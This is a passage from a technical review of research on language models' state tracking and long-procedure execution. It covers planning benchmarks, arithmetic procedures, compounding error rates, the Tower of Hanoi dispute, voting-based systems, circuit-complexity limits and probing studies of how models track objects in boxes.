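A plan that passes VAL meets the preconditions of every action, and some of the models' plans have hundreds of steps. A model may be able to write such plans without tracking the full state after each step. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by moving every block to the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. That method requires information about the starting and goal towers, but hardly any about the states in between.

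Bohnet and colleagues saw signs that Gemini 3 Pro was using a fixed strategy when they put two goal blocks in each tower instead of one, so that clearing one goal block could affect another. The model solved about as many problems as before, but it found a shortest plan only 10% of the time, down from 21%, and its valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary.

A planner also needs only one good action at each step. On ACPBench Hard, o1-preview named an action that led toward the goal in 80% of cases but listed all the legal actions in only 44%. A model can therefore plan well without being able to list every legal action.

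A model can answer questions about states and single actions accurately and still fail to plan a sequence of actions. Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Granite Code on ACPBench questions from eight domains, including Blocksworld. Its accuracy on yes/no questions from those domains rose from 51% to 96%, and it did about as well on four-option questions. But on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, the number of correct plans rose only from 24 to 44. The small model may have been at a disadvantage when writing out a plan, because it had learned only to pick from options.

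The most direct evidence is from July 2026. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave ACPBench Hard to models of up to 27 billion parameters from three families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite. Each model answered directly or with a chain of thought, and most also worked with a scratchpad of files. The researchers then used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to ask how many separate abilities the pattern of right and wrong answers requires. In its simplest form, each model has one ability θ and each question one difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer is

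P = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A version with two abilities multiplies two such terms:

P = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

A model with a 90% chance on the first term and a 20% chance on the second has an 18% chance of answering correctly, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. This version fitted the answers best after a penalty for its extra parameters. A version that let the two abilities compensate for each other did worse than the version with a single ability.

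Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It covers what is usually meant by state tracking, which is knowing which actions are legal now, what they change, and where a plan goes wrong. This ability improved quickly with model size and with chain of thought. The second, structural enumeration, concerns what can or must happen across all possible sequences of actions, as in the reachability and landmark tasks, and it barely changed with either. If the distinction holds, a single score for "planning ability" does not show which of the two has improved.

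The second ability may partly reflect answer format. Applicability belongs to the first group because it concerns only the current state, but it was harder on the second scale than reachability or landmarks. All three tasks require the model to search a large set of possibilities for its answer. The tasks differed less when answers were supplied. On action reachability, the models got about 3% of open questions right and 63% of yes/no questions, where guessing gets 50%.

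To find out where the search fails, Huang and colleagues gave the largest Qwen3.5 model a complete, verified list of what can be reached, which raised its reachability score from 56.9% to 70.0%. A misleading list lowered the score, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. They take this to mean that the model can use such a list but can't produce one. When the model had to write a program to list the possible states, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem into code incorrectly. Every answer was correct when the program's list was correct.

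Even with the complete list, 30% of reachability answers were wrong, although answering then requires little more than finding something that isn't on the list. The list did not help with landmarks (53.8% without it, 52.3% with it) and helped only slightly with action reachability. The claim that listing possibilities is the bottleneck therefore rests mainly on one of the three tasks.

Huang and colleagues did not test any of the models that rivalled the planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro could hardly have solved 245 competition problems without some ability to look ahead, so that ability may develop in larger models or with training that the open models lack. Or writing one working plan may require much less of that ability than naming a fact that no plan can bring about. Running ACPBench Hard on the strongest planning models, without a tight limit on answer length, would help distinguish these explanations.

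## Carrying out long procedures

In a planning problem, a model has to choose its own actions. In other tests, the prompt gives every step, or a rule that determines it, and the model only has to carry the steps out, so a wrong answer can't come from a poor plan. These tests measure how often a model gets a single step right and how quickly its mistakes add up.

### Arithmetic with up to 95 steps

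*When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, from May 2026, uses procedures that need only basic arithmetic. Here is a short one, with the correct values on the right:

```
S1 = x            8
S2 = y            7
S3 = S1 + S2     15
S4 = S3 - S2      8
S5 = S4 - S2      1
S6 = S4 - S2      1
S7 = S2 + S5      8
return S7
```

The first two lines only load the inputs, so this procedure has five steps. The researchers generated 55,000 examples with 5 to 95 steps and gave them to 15 open-weight models, most of them reasoning models. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95 steps.

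The models almost never recovered from a wrong first answer. Accepting any later answer in the same output raised accuracy by only 0.03 points. This comparison doesn't measure how often models correct themselves before giving their first answer.

The long procedures are harder because of both their length and their arithmetic. Repeated multiplication produced values of up to 191 digits, and answers of any size had to match the reference to three decimal places. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. When no value in the calculation reached 100, average accuracy for 13 of the models fell from 59.6% on procedures of up to 15 steps to 33.6% on those with 85 or more, so by this measure length lowers accuracy by about 26 points.

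Formatting also contributed to the failures. The prompt contained conflicting instructions to show every intermediate step and to give only the final answer. Outputs with no readable answer made up 29% of failures at 5 steps and 43% at 95 steps.

For the ten models that usually showed their work, the researchers checked each step against the model's own earlier values. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in 5-step procedures to 28% in 95-step ones. Most first errors were arithmetic slips, some of them tiny. With a tolerance of 1% instead of 0.1%, the error-free share for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, rose from 52% to 85%. State-tracking errors, such as using the wrong variable or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as the procedures got longer.

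Procedures that use values from further back were also harder. The paper reports a drop of about 24 points when steps can use values from up to seven steps back, but its table for the same ten models shows a drop from 32.4% to 22.1%, or about 10 points.

The averages also understate how well the largest models did on the easier material. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 96.8% right on a set of 2,000 procedures, spread evenly over all the lengths, in which the inputs were between 0 and 1 and each step used only recent values.

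### Multiplying the reliability of single steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets N steps in a row right with probability p^N. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to 50%:

N = ln 0.5 / ln p

For p = 0.863, this is −0.693 / −0.147, or about 4.7 steps. The table gives other values.

| Reliability per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 95% success | Success on 100 steps |
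|---|---|---|---|
| 0.863 | 4.7 | 0.3 | almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 51 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 513 | 99% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete procedures about ten times as long with the same success rate. A model with 99% reliability per step would look nearly perfect on a test of single actions but would fail most 100-step procedures. The planning results imply much higher reliability in the strongest recent models. A model needs about 99.86% reliability per step to write valid 500-step plans even half the time.

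The formula also explains why researchers score single steps and whole procedures separately. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, had models run finite-state machines, which move between states according to fixed rules, like a turnstile that unlocks after a coin and locks again after a push. Performance fell as the runs got longer and the rules branched more. The researchers conclude that models can mimic an algorithm briefly but can't sustain it. A decline with length is weak evidence for this on its own, because even a model that applied the rules correctly 99% of the time would complete only about 60% of 50-turn runs without error.

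The formula applies to one model doing one kind of step, and it can be badly wrong for averages over models and operations. The 63% average on five-step arithmetic procedures implies a reliability of 91.2% per step, which would leave 0.015% correct at 95 steps. The actual average was 20%, because weak models and hard operations already fail on short procedures, while strong models keep succeeding at easy operations on long ones.

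### Three tasks at depths of 5 to 50

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to five models on three tasks. In the first, a model follows rotations, swaps and shifts of a 3 × 3 grid of numbers. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, it keeps track of alliances and rivalries among ten parties, where each new relation can imply others. Each model attempted each task 40 times at every depth from 5 to 50 steps, in increments of five.

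The table gives the fitted reliability per step, followed by the length at which success falls to half.

| | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 (9 steps) | 0.987 (53) | 0.863 (4.7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 (10) | 0.950 (14) | 0.736 (2.3) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0.924 (9) | 0.955 (15) | 0.684 (1.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 (1.5) | 0.767 (2.6) | too low to fit |
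| GPT-4o mini | 0.688 (1.9) | 0.634 (1.5) | too low to fit |

Chapra and colleagues write that the formula explains more than 90% of the variation on the first two tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the grid don't support this.

| Steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, observed (%) | 98 | 90 | 68 | 58 | 58 | 55 |
| Variables, formula (%) | 94 | 88 | 77 | 68 | 59 | 52 |
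| Grid, observed (%) | 58 | 25 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Grid, formula (%) | 69 | 48 | 23 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

The formula works fairly well on the variables. On the grid, its values are far too high at 10 and 20 steps and too low at 50, and it explains only about a quarter of the variation over all ten depths.

One reason is that the formula assumes a constant chance of error at each step, regardless of earlier errors. Chapra and colleagues acknowledge that errors are correlated, since one mistake corrupts everything that depends on it, and conclude that real success must fall faster than the formula predicts. This doesn't follow, because a run fails at its first error, and later errors can't make a perfect run any less likely. For a given average error rate, concentrating the errors in fewer runs makes perfect runs more likely. Suppose 100 runs of ten steps contain 100 errors. If the errors fall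 at random, about 35 runs will be perfect, but if they are all in the same ten runs, 90 will be.

The written steps contained an error in 14.5% of all correct answers, and in 56% of the few correct answers Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave on alliances.

The alliance task needs the most caution. Claude's success is estimated to fall to half at 4.7 steps, which is below the shortest length tested, and at five steps Claude scored 35%, not the 48% that the formula gives. Each step also involves much more work than in the other tasks, because one new alliance may change many of the 45 relations among ten parties. The low reliability may therefore reflect the size of each step more than the number of steps.

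Chapra and colleagues suggest that the architecture of language models causes the failure on alliances, but their evidence is thin. Claude still scored zero when told to restate all the relations after each of 15 updates, but giving each party a labelled slot in the output raised its score to 20%. They name the lack of reasoning models as their main limitation, and all five models they tested are now old.

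### What goes wrong, and whether it gets worse

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) classifies the errors in failed attempts at state-tracking problems. In its main task, a model rearranges a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours until the row matches a target.

| Type of failure | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Mixing up parts of the state | 35% |
| Applying an operation incorrectly | 27% |
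| Stopping too early | 21% |
| Going in circles | 11% |
| Inventing the state altogether | 6% |

The first two types of error, 62% of the total, would also make a model fail at a procedure with every step given. Stopping early and going in circles are partly search failures, because the model has to find the swaps itself.

Accuracy fell to 50% at a depth of 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. The best of the twelve, the reasoning model o3-mini, lasted only three swaps longer than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which isn't a reasoning model. GPT-4o fell from 78% at 10 swaps to 34% at 30, which is faster than a constant error rate would predict. Guo and colleagues therefore let the chance of an error grow with each step *d*:

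error at step *d* = 0.02 + 0.001*d*

By this formula, the error rate is about 2% at the start and 5% by step 30, and the chance of a run with no errors falls to half after 22 steps. If the error rate stayed at 2%, that would take 34 steps. The researchers attribute the increase to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, spreading more thinly as the text gets longer.

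Guo and colleagues' design can't fully separate the number of steps from the difficulty of each step. A row of 8 items never needs more than 28 swaps between neighbours, so every problem that needs more uses a longer row, with more to track at each step. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions and gained less than one point. They interpret this as a sign of an architectural limit, but one small model and a small training set are weak evidence for that.

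### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 paper from Apple, brought press coverage to how models carry out procedures. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making each one gradually larger. Most of the argument since then has been about the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method for *n* disks is to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the total is 2^n − 1.

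The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones, at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic weakness in following logical steps, since executing a known method should be much easier than finding one.

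Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month in a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It makes three main objections:

- Long answers run into output limits, and some models stopped on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
- Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle is impossible for more than five pairs, but the models scored zero for failing to solve it.
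- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones.

The objection about output limits is weak for eight disks, because a solution takes about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, and the models had up to 64,000. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen put the limit at about seven disks, on the assumption that models write out the whole list again after each move. Lawsen corrected this after readers objected, and now argues that models stop before they reach the real limit. The programs that models write to solve the puzzle don't settle the matter either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model can recall the code without being able to carry out the moves. Lawsen also says that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

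The second objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They point out that models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and added evidence that output limits didn't cause the failures. On the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, models typically made their first wrong move within the first 100 or so.

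*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports them on this point, since none of the models it tested on the Tower of Hanoi reached the 30,000-token limit.

Even so, performance can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, which corresponds to a constant reliability of 99.33% per move. The table shows the success rates that the same reliability would produce with other numbers of disks.

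| Disks | Moves | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this drops sharply, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did fall to nearly zero at nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues argue that chance errors can't be the main cause, because the model's accuracy also collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. But a model that always picks its most likely word can still pick the wrong one. A better argument against a constant error rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Larger puzzles apparently also made each move less reliable.

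In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long outputs explain models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. To keep each answer short, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position already reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on and often made legal moves back and forth endlessly. Output length was therefore not the main problem. However, a model that resumes in the middle of the puzzle also has to work out which move comes next, so this test doesn't measure execution alone.

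On solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. This requires almost no state tracking, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back to fetch the next. They can repeat this until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings, and every actor stays beside their own agent throughout. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-seat boat, where very few sequences work.

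### Splitting a procedure into parts

Splitting a long procedure into parts doesn't by itself make success more likely. If each step is 99% reliable, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time, and so do ten parts of ten steps, because each part succeeds 90.4% of the time and 0.904 to the tenth power is 0.37. Splitting helps if shorter prompts make each step more reliable, or if something checks each part before the next begins. If a checker caught every failed part and the model could try each part up to three times, the overall success rate would rise to 99%.

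Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that splitting is necessary. The proof concerns how well a model's internal state separates a correct line of reasoning from an incorrect one. If every step shrinks this separation by at least a fixed proportion, it decays exponentially, and beyond some length the model is close to guessing. The conclusion follows from the premise, but Liao assumes the steady shrinkage instead of deriving it from how language models work.

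A practical version of splitting keeps only the state. *SKILL.state* (2026) describes a system in which each prompt contains the fixed procedure, a structured record of the current state and the latest observation. After the model updates the record, the system discards its reasoning. For the omelette, the model would see the recipe and a note that the egg mixture is in the bowl and the butter has melted, but not the earlier steps. If each prompt instead repeated everything so far, the model would read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps' worth of history over a 100-step procedure. With a record of fixed size, the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps. However, nothing in the record distinguishes an error from a correct entry.

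*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task as far as possible, so that each model call handles one step. Its system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, MAKER samples several answers, discards those with warning signs, and accepts the first answer to get *k* votes ahead of every other.

The voting is what makes a million steps possible. If each vote is right with probability p, there is only one wrong alternative and the votes are independent, the wrong answer wins with probability

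1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a million, so a perfect run of 1,048,575 moves would have a 34% chance. Requiring a lead of four raises that to 99%. The result shows that language models can take part in very long procedures, but it was produced by the whole system, including a program that divides the work, passes on the state and counts the votes.

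Voting fails if a model usually makes the same mistake. With p = 0.4, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time, but the winner of a vote with a lead of three is wrong 77% of the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this happens with models given the best strategy for two of the Apple puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.

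Isolating each step generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no single move wrong in more than 8% of attempts. In checkers, the models got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. On those, they usually chose the correct move but wrote down the new board incorrectly. o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long row of identical red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. These errors are more like miscounting letters than misunderstanding the procedure. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent them, but they haven't tested this.

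The paper's own remedy is to look ahead. The system first collects several independent answers for the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, the model writes out eight steps at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The system discards sequences that contradict the steps already accepted and takes a vote among the rest. The model sometimes gets a step wrong when it comes first in a sequence but right when the sequence starts from an earlier position. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which o4-mini solved the whole checkers puzzle.

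| Pieces per side | Moves | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

LEAD did better with 13 pieces per side than with 12, which a formula based on length alone can't explain. It used about 7 million tokens for a solution with 13 pieces per side, compared with 1.5 million for voting on isolated steps. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 pieces per side (323 moves) in 80% of runs, using about 43 million tokens per run.

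The hard steps differed from model to model. A vote among several models might therefore succeed where repeated votes from one model can't, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

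## What models compute while they track state: theory and internal measurements

Benchmarks measure error rates on long procedures from what models write. Mathematical results on what a model can compute before it writes anything, and measurements of its activations, help explain these errors.

### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer, attention lets each token's representation draw on those of earlier tokens. After the final layer, the last token's representation determines what the model writes next. Designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so if it has to answer without writing intermediate steps, it has as many layers for a procedure of 800 steps as for one of 8.

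This does no harm for some kinds of state. In the standard boxes test, the last sentence that names an object determines where it is, and a model can process all the sentences at once. Swaps are harder because each one's effect can depend on the earlier ones. Suppose one of five identical cups in a row hides a ball, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, and so on. The sentences describing the swaps don't mention the ball, and whether a swap moves it depends on where the earlier swaps left it.

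### Eight swaps in three rounds

Following the ball one swap at a time takes eight rounds for eight swaps. Combining the swaps first is quicker. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, which can be written as a list of where the cup from each position ends up. For example, swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves the cup in position 1 to position 3, the cup in 2 to 1 and the cup in 3 to 2. The table combines eight swaps this way: 1–2, 2–3, 4–5, 1–4, 3–5, 2–4, 1–5 and 1–2.

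| Round | Swaps combined | From 1 to | From 2 to | From 3 to | From 4 to | From 5 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and second | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | third and fourth | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | fifth and sixth | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | seventh and eighth | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | first to fourth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | fifth to eighth | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | all eight | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

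The last row follows from the two above it. The first four swaps move a cup from position 1 to position 3, and the other four move a cup from 3 to 2, so a ball that starts in position 1 ends in position 2.

A model could do all the combinations in a round at once, because none depends on another's result. Each extra round doubles the number of swaps covered, so three rounds handle 8 swaps, ten handle 1,024, and *n* swaps take log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. The depth this method needs therefore grows slowly with the length of the procedure.

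### The limit and its assumptions

Probably no cleverer method avoids this growth. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the argument, which compares models with circuits made of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve at a depth that stays fixed as the input grows, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown earlier that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. A second class, NC¹, allows only gates with two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the length, as the rounds in the table do. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, because every other problem in the class can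 be converted into it. If TC⁰ contained this problem, it would contain all of NC¹.

The conclusion therefore depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Specialists widely believe it, but it was still unproved in July 2026, according to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026). A month earlier, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) listed proving strong limits on general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. The proof also assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, which real models satisfy easily. The proof concerns inputs of unlimited length and a method that is always right, so it doesn't give a length at which any particular model must fail.

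Failures on short tests need another explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo already did badly on the hand-swapping test after two swaps, which a single round could combine. The test also belongs to the easier class, because it involves only three people and the hard class begins with five objects. Every arrangement of three things is a rotation of the original order, with or without one extra swap. A model therefore only needs to keep track of whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even and how far the row has rotated, and a fixed number of layers can do both.

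Wording can also change which class a task belongs to. Merrill and colleagues point out that a story in which people trade coins can be of the hard kind, but the boxes test as Kim and Schuster worded it is not. Chess moves are hard to follow if the text gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches, and may be easier in standard notation, which also names the piece. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) had cited the boxes test as a relative of the five-object problem, which is true of the general idea but not of the test as worded. Most recipe steps name what they act on, so recipes probably rarely require the hard kind of tracking.

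In their 2024 paper, Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions of state-space models such as Mamba have the same limit as transformers. These models had looked better suited to tracking state because they update a running summary after every token. The recurrent neural network, an older design, changes its summary in a more flexible way and can track five objects with a single layer.

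They also trained models from scratch on sequences of rearrangements with 60 possible outcomes, to find the fewest layers that gave more than 90% accuracy at each length. The recurrent network needed one layer at every length. Transformers, Mamba and an earlier state-space model needed more layers as the sequences got longer. This agrees with the theory but only weakly confirms it, because the same models also needed more layers on a comparison problem that lies in TC⁰. The researchers say that either these models can't express a solution of fixed depth or training doesn't find one.

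### What trained transformers learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the internals of transformers that had learned to track state. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained on ordinary text and some not, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every step.

One of their methods was activation patching. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, copied activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that those activations affected it. As in the table of cups, the opening stretch of the sequence whose activations no longer affected the answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected if the model had already merged those steps into later ones. The share of arrangements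 that probes could read correctly also grew roughly exponentially with depth.

Other models used a shortcut first. An arrangement that can be reached in an even number of swaps can never be reached in an odd number, so eight swaps can produce only 60 of the 120 arrangements of five cups. In their early layers, these models computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which doesn't take more layers as the sequence gets longer. They then combined steps to choose among the remaining arrangements. They generally handled sequences longer than those in training less well. Past a certain length, they could still tell whether the number of swaps was odd or even but no longer gave the right arrangement.

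The method a model learned depended on its design, its starting weights and the order of the training examples. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pretrained Pythia models tended to combine steps without the shortcut, while those that were not pretrained tended to use it. Training a model to predict odd or even before the main task pushed it towards the shortcut.

Li and colleagues found no model that stepped through the sequence one rearrangement per layer. They also found none that solved the three-object version at a fixed depth, although such a solution exists. They identify methods only by the traces each would produce, so a different method with the same traces remains possible. They leave open whether models use similar methods for situations described in ordinary language.

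### Why writing out the steps removes the limit

A model that writes a chain of thought runs through all its layers for every token, and each run can use the tokens written before it. If the model writes the order of the cups after each swap, no run has to apply more than one swap to the order already written. More swaps then make the text longer but don't increase the number of layers needed.

According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth can track any system with a finite number of states if the notes it writes grow in proportion to the input. If the notes grow only with the logarithm of the input, the transformer remains within TC⁰. The growing length of GPT-4o's answers in the hand-swapping test is consistent with this.

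The result guarantees only that a correct procedure exists, and a model can still make a mistake in any of the written steps.

### Probes and the contents of boxes

Most probes are linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. If such a probe can read off a fact, the activations contain that fact in a simple form, but the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the activations may still contain the fact in a form too complicated for a linear classifier.

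Tang and colleagues used probes to find out how language models solve the boxes test. A model might keep a record of all seven boxes and update it as it reads, or it might wait until it knows which box the question is about and collect only the information about that box. They examined three models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, at the last word of the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the".

They trained 100 probes, one for each possible object, to predict which of the seven boxes the object was in or whether it was absent. Another 100 probes predicted only whether the object was in the box asked about. Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given story and are easy to classify, so the scores below count only objects that the text mentions.

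| What the probe had to read | Accuracy, CodeLlama-13B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Location of each object among all the boxes | under 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Whether the object is in the box asked about | near 0.9 | 0.5 |

So at the last word, the model had information on the box in the question but no usable running record of all the boxes. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results. Probes for whether the text had mentioned an object also did well, so the model encoded which objects had appeared without sorting them by box.

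The 0.9 is close to what a probe could score by always answering "not in this box." In the three-operation example from the boxes test, the text mentions nine objects, and eight of them are in some box at the end, so that answer would be right for 55 of the 63 pairs of object and box, or 87%. Precision and recall are more informative. When these probes predicted that an object was in the box, they were right 57% of the time, and they found 63% of the objects that were there, for an F1 of about 0.60.

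A model could also spread a running record over many tokens, where a probe of the last word would miss it. Tang and colleagues therefore trained probes on the box number in each operation, to test whether the model had worked out that box's contents by then. Accuracy was again high (88%), but precision was 13% and recall 29%, for an F1 of about 0.18. The model evidently works out a box's contents only once the question names that box.

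Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model goes through the operations on that box in order, with earlier states appearing in earlier layers, and found no such sequence. The model appears to take in all the relevant sentences in parallel, unlike the transformers Li and colleagues studied, which merged steps layer by layer. Tang and colleagues think the difference comes from the text, because their operations name the objects and the rearrangements in Li and colleagues' study do not.

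CodeLlama-13B was also bad at the task. With the plain prompt used for the probes, it gave the full contents of a box correctly 1% to 23% of the time, depending on how many operations had affected the box. Many of the errors came from empty boxes, for which it rarely answered "nothing". Tang and colleagues ran most experiments only on stories where the first object the model named was correct. Llama 3.1 70B reached 91% after one operation and 57% after seven when the prompt included two solved examples, but the probing used a prompt without examples. Solved examples changed some of the internal measurements on CodeLlama, so the mechanism may differ under the conditions where models do best.

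### How models put objects in and take them out

To answer a question about an object put into a box, the model uses attention heads, the components of a layer that copy information from one token to another. At the sentence that puts the watch into Box 1, one group of heads links the watch to the box. Other heads pass on that sentence's position in the story, and a final group uses the position to find the watch and make it a likely next word. The model handles the opening description in much the same way, with partly different heads.

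Removal is harder to study because its effect is the absence of a word. Tang and colleagues compared how strongly a model favoured an object when the text did and did not include a sentence removing it. The sentence made the object less likely relative to the others, even when it was about a different box than the one in the question.

They then trained probes to classify each object-box pair as "existing", "removed" or neither. The probes could detect a "removed" tag at both the object's word and the box number. Erasing the tag at the object's word made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number changed nothing. The tag the model uses is thus attached to the object alone, so a sentence that takes the jar out of Box 2 suppresses the jar in every box.

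This never lowers a model's score on the boxes test, because each object is in only one box and no step removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it. Some models without code training, including Llama 2 13B, showed the same pattern, so training on code is probably not the cause.

### Three cases that the tag gets wrong

If a tag has no box number, the model should make errors in stories that the original test leaves out. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 short stories for each of three cases. The last two columns give the share of stories in which the model behaved as if the object had disappeared everywhere.

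| Case | Example | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | hat | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Same object in two boxes | The pill is in Box 0, and a jar and a pill are in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | jar and pill | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Object put back | The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Remove the peach, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | apple and peach | 0.62 | 0.01 |

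This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers predicted the failures from the activations before testing for them. They also erased the tag in the stories where the model had failed. At the best layer, this repaired 66% of CodeLlama's failures on removals from the wrong box and 73% on objects in two boxes, but only 24% on objects put back, where the model also has to get the order of two operations right.

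The case of the wrong box is the least clear test of understanding. In a planning domain, the action would not be applicable and the hat would stay where it is. A person given the same instruction might assume the speaker got the number wrong and take the hat out of Box 3. The other two cases have only one sensible answer, and both occur in real procedures. For example, a cook may drain the water from one of two pots, or take a pan off the heat and return it later.

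The larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, almost never failed when an object returned, so it must have some way of letting a later sentence override the tag. Tang and colleagues also saw signs of a signal tied to the particular box, though the tag usually outweighs it.

### Decoding whole stories

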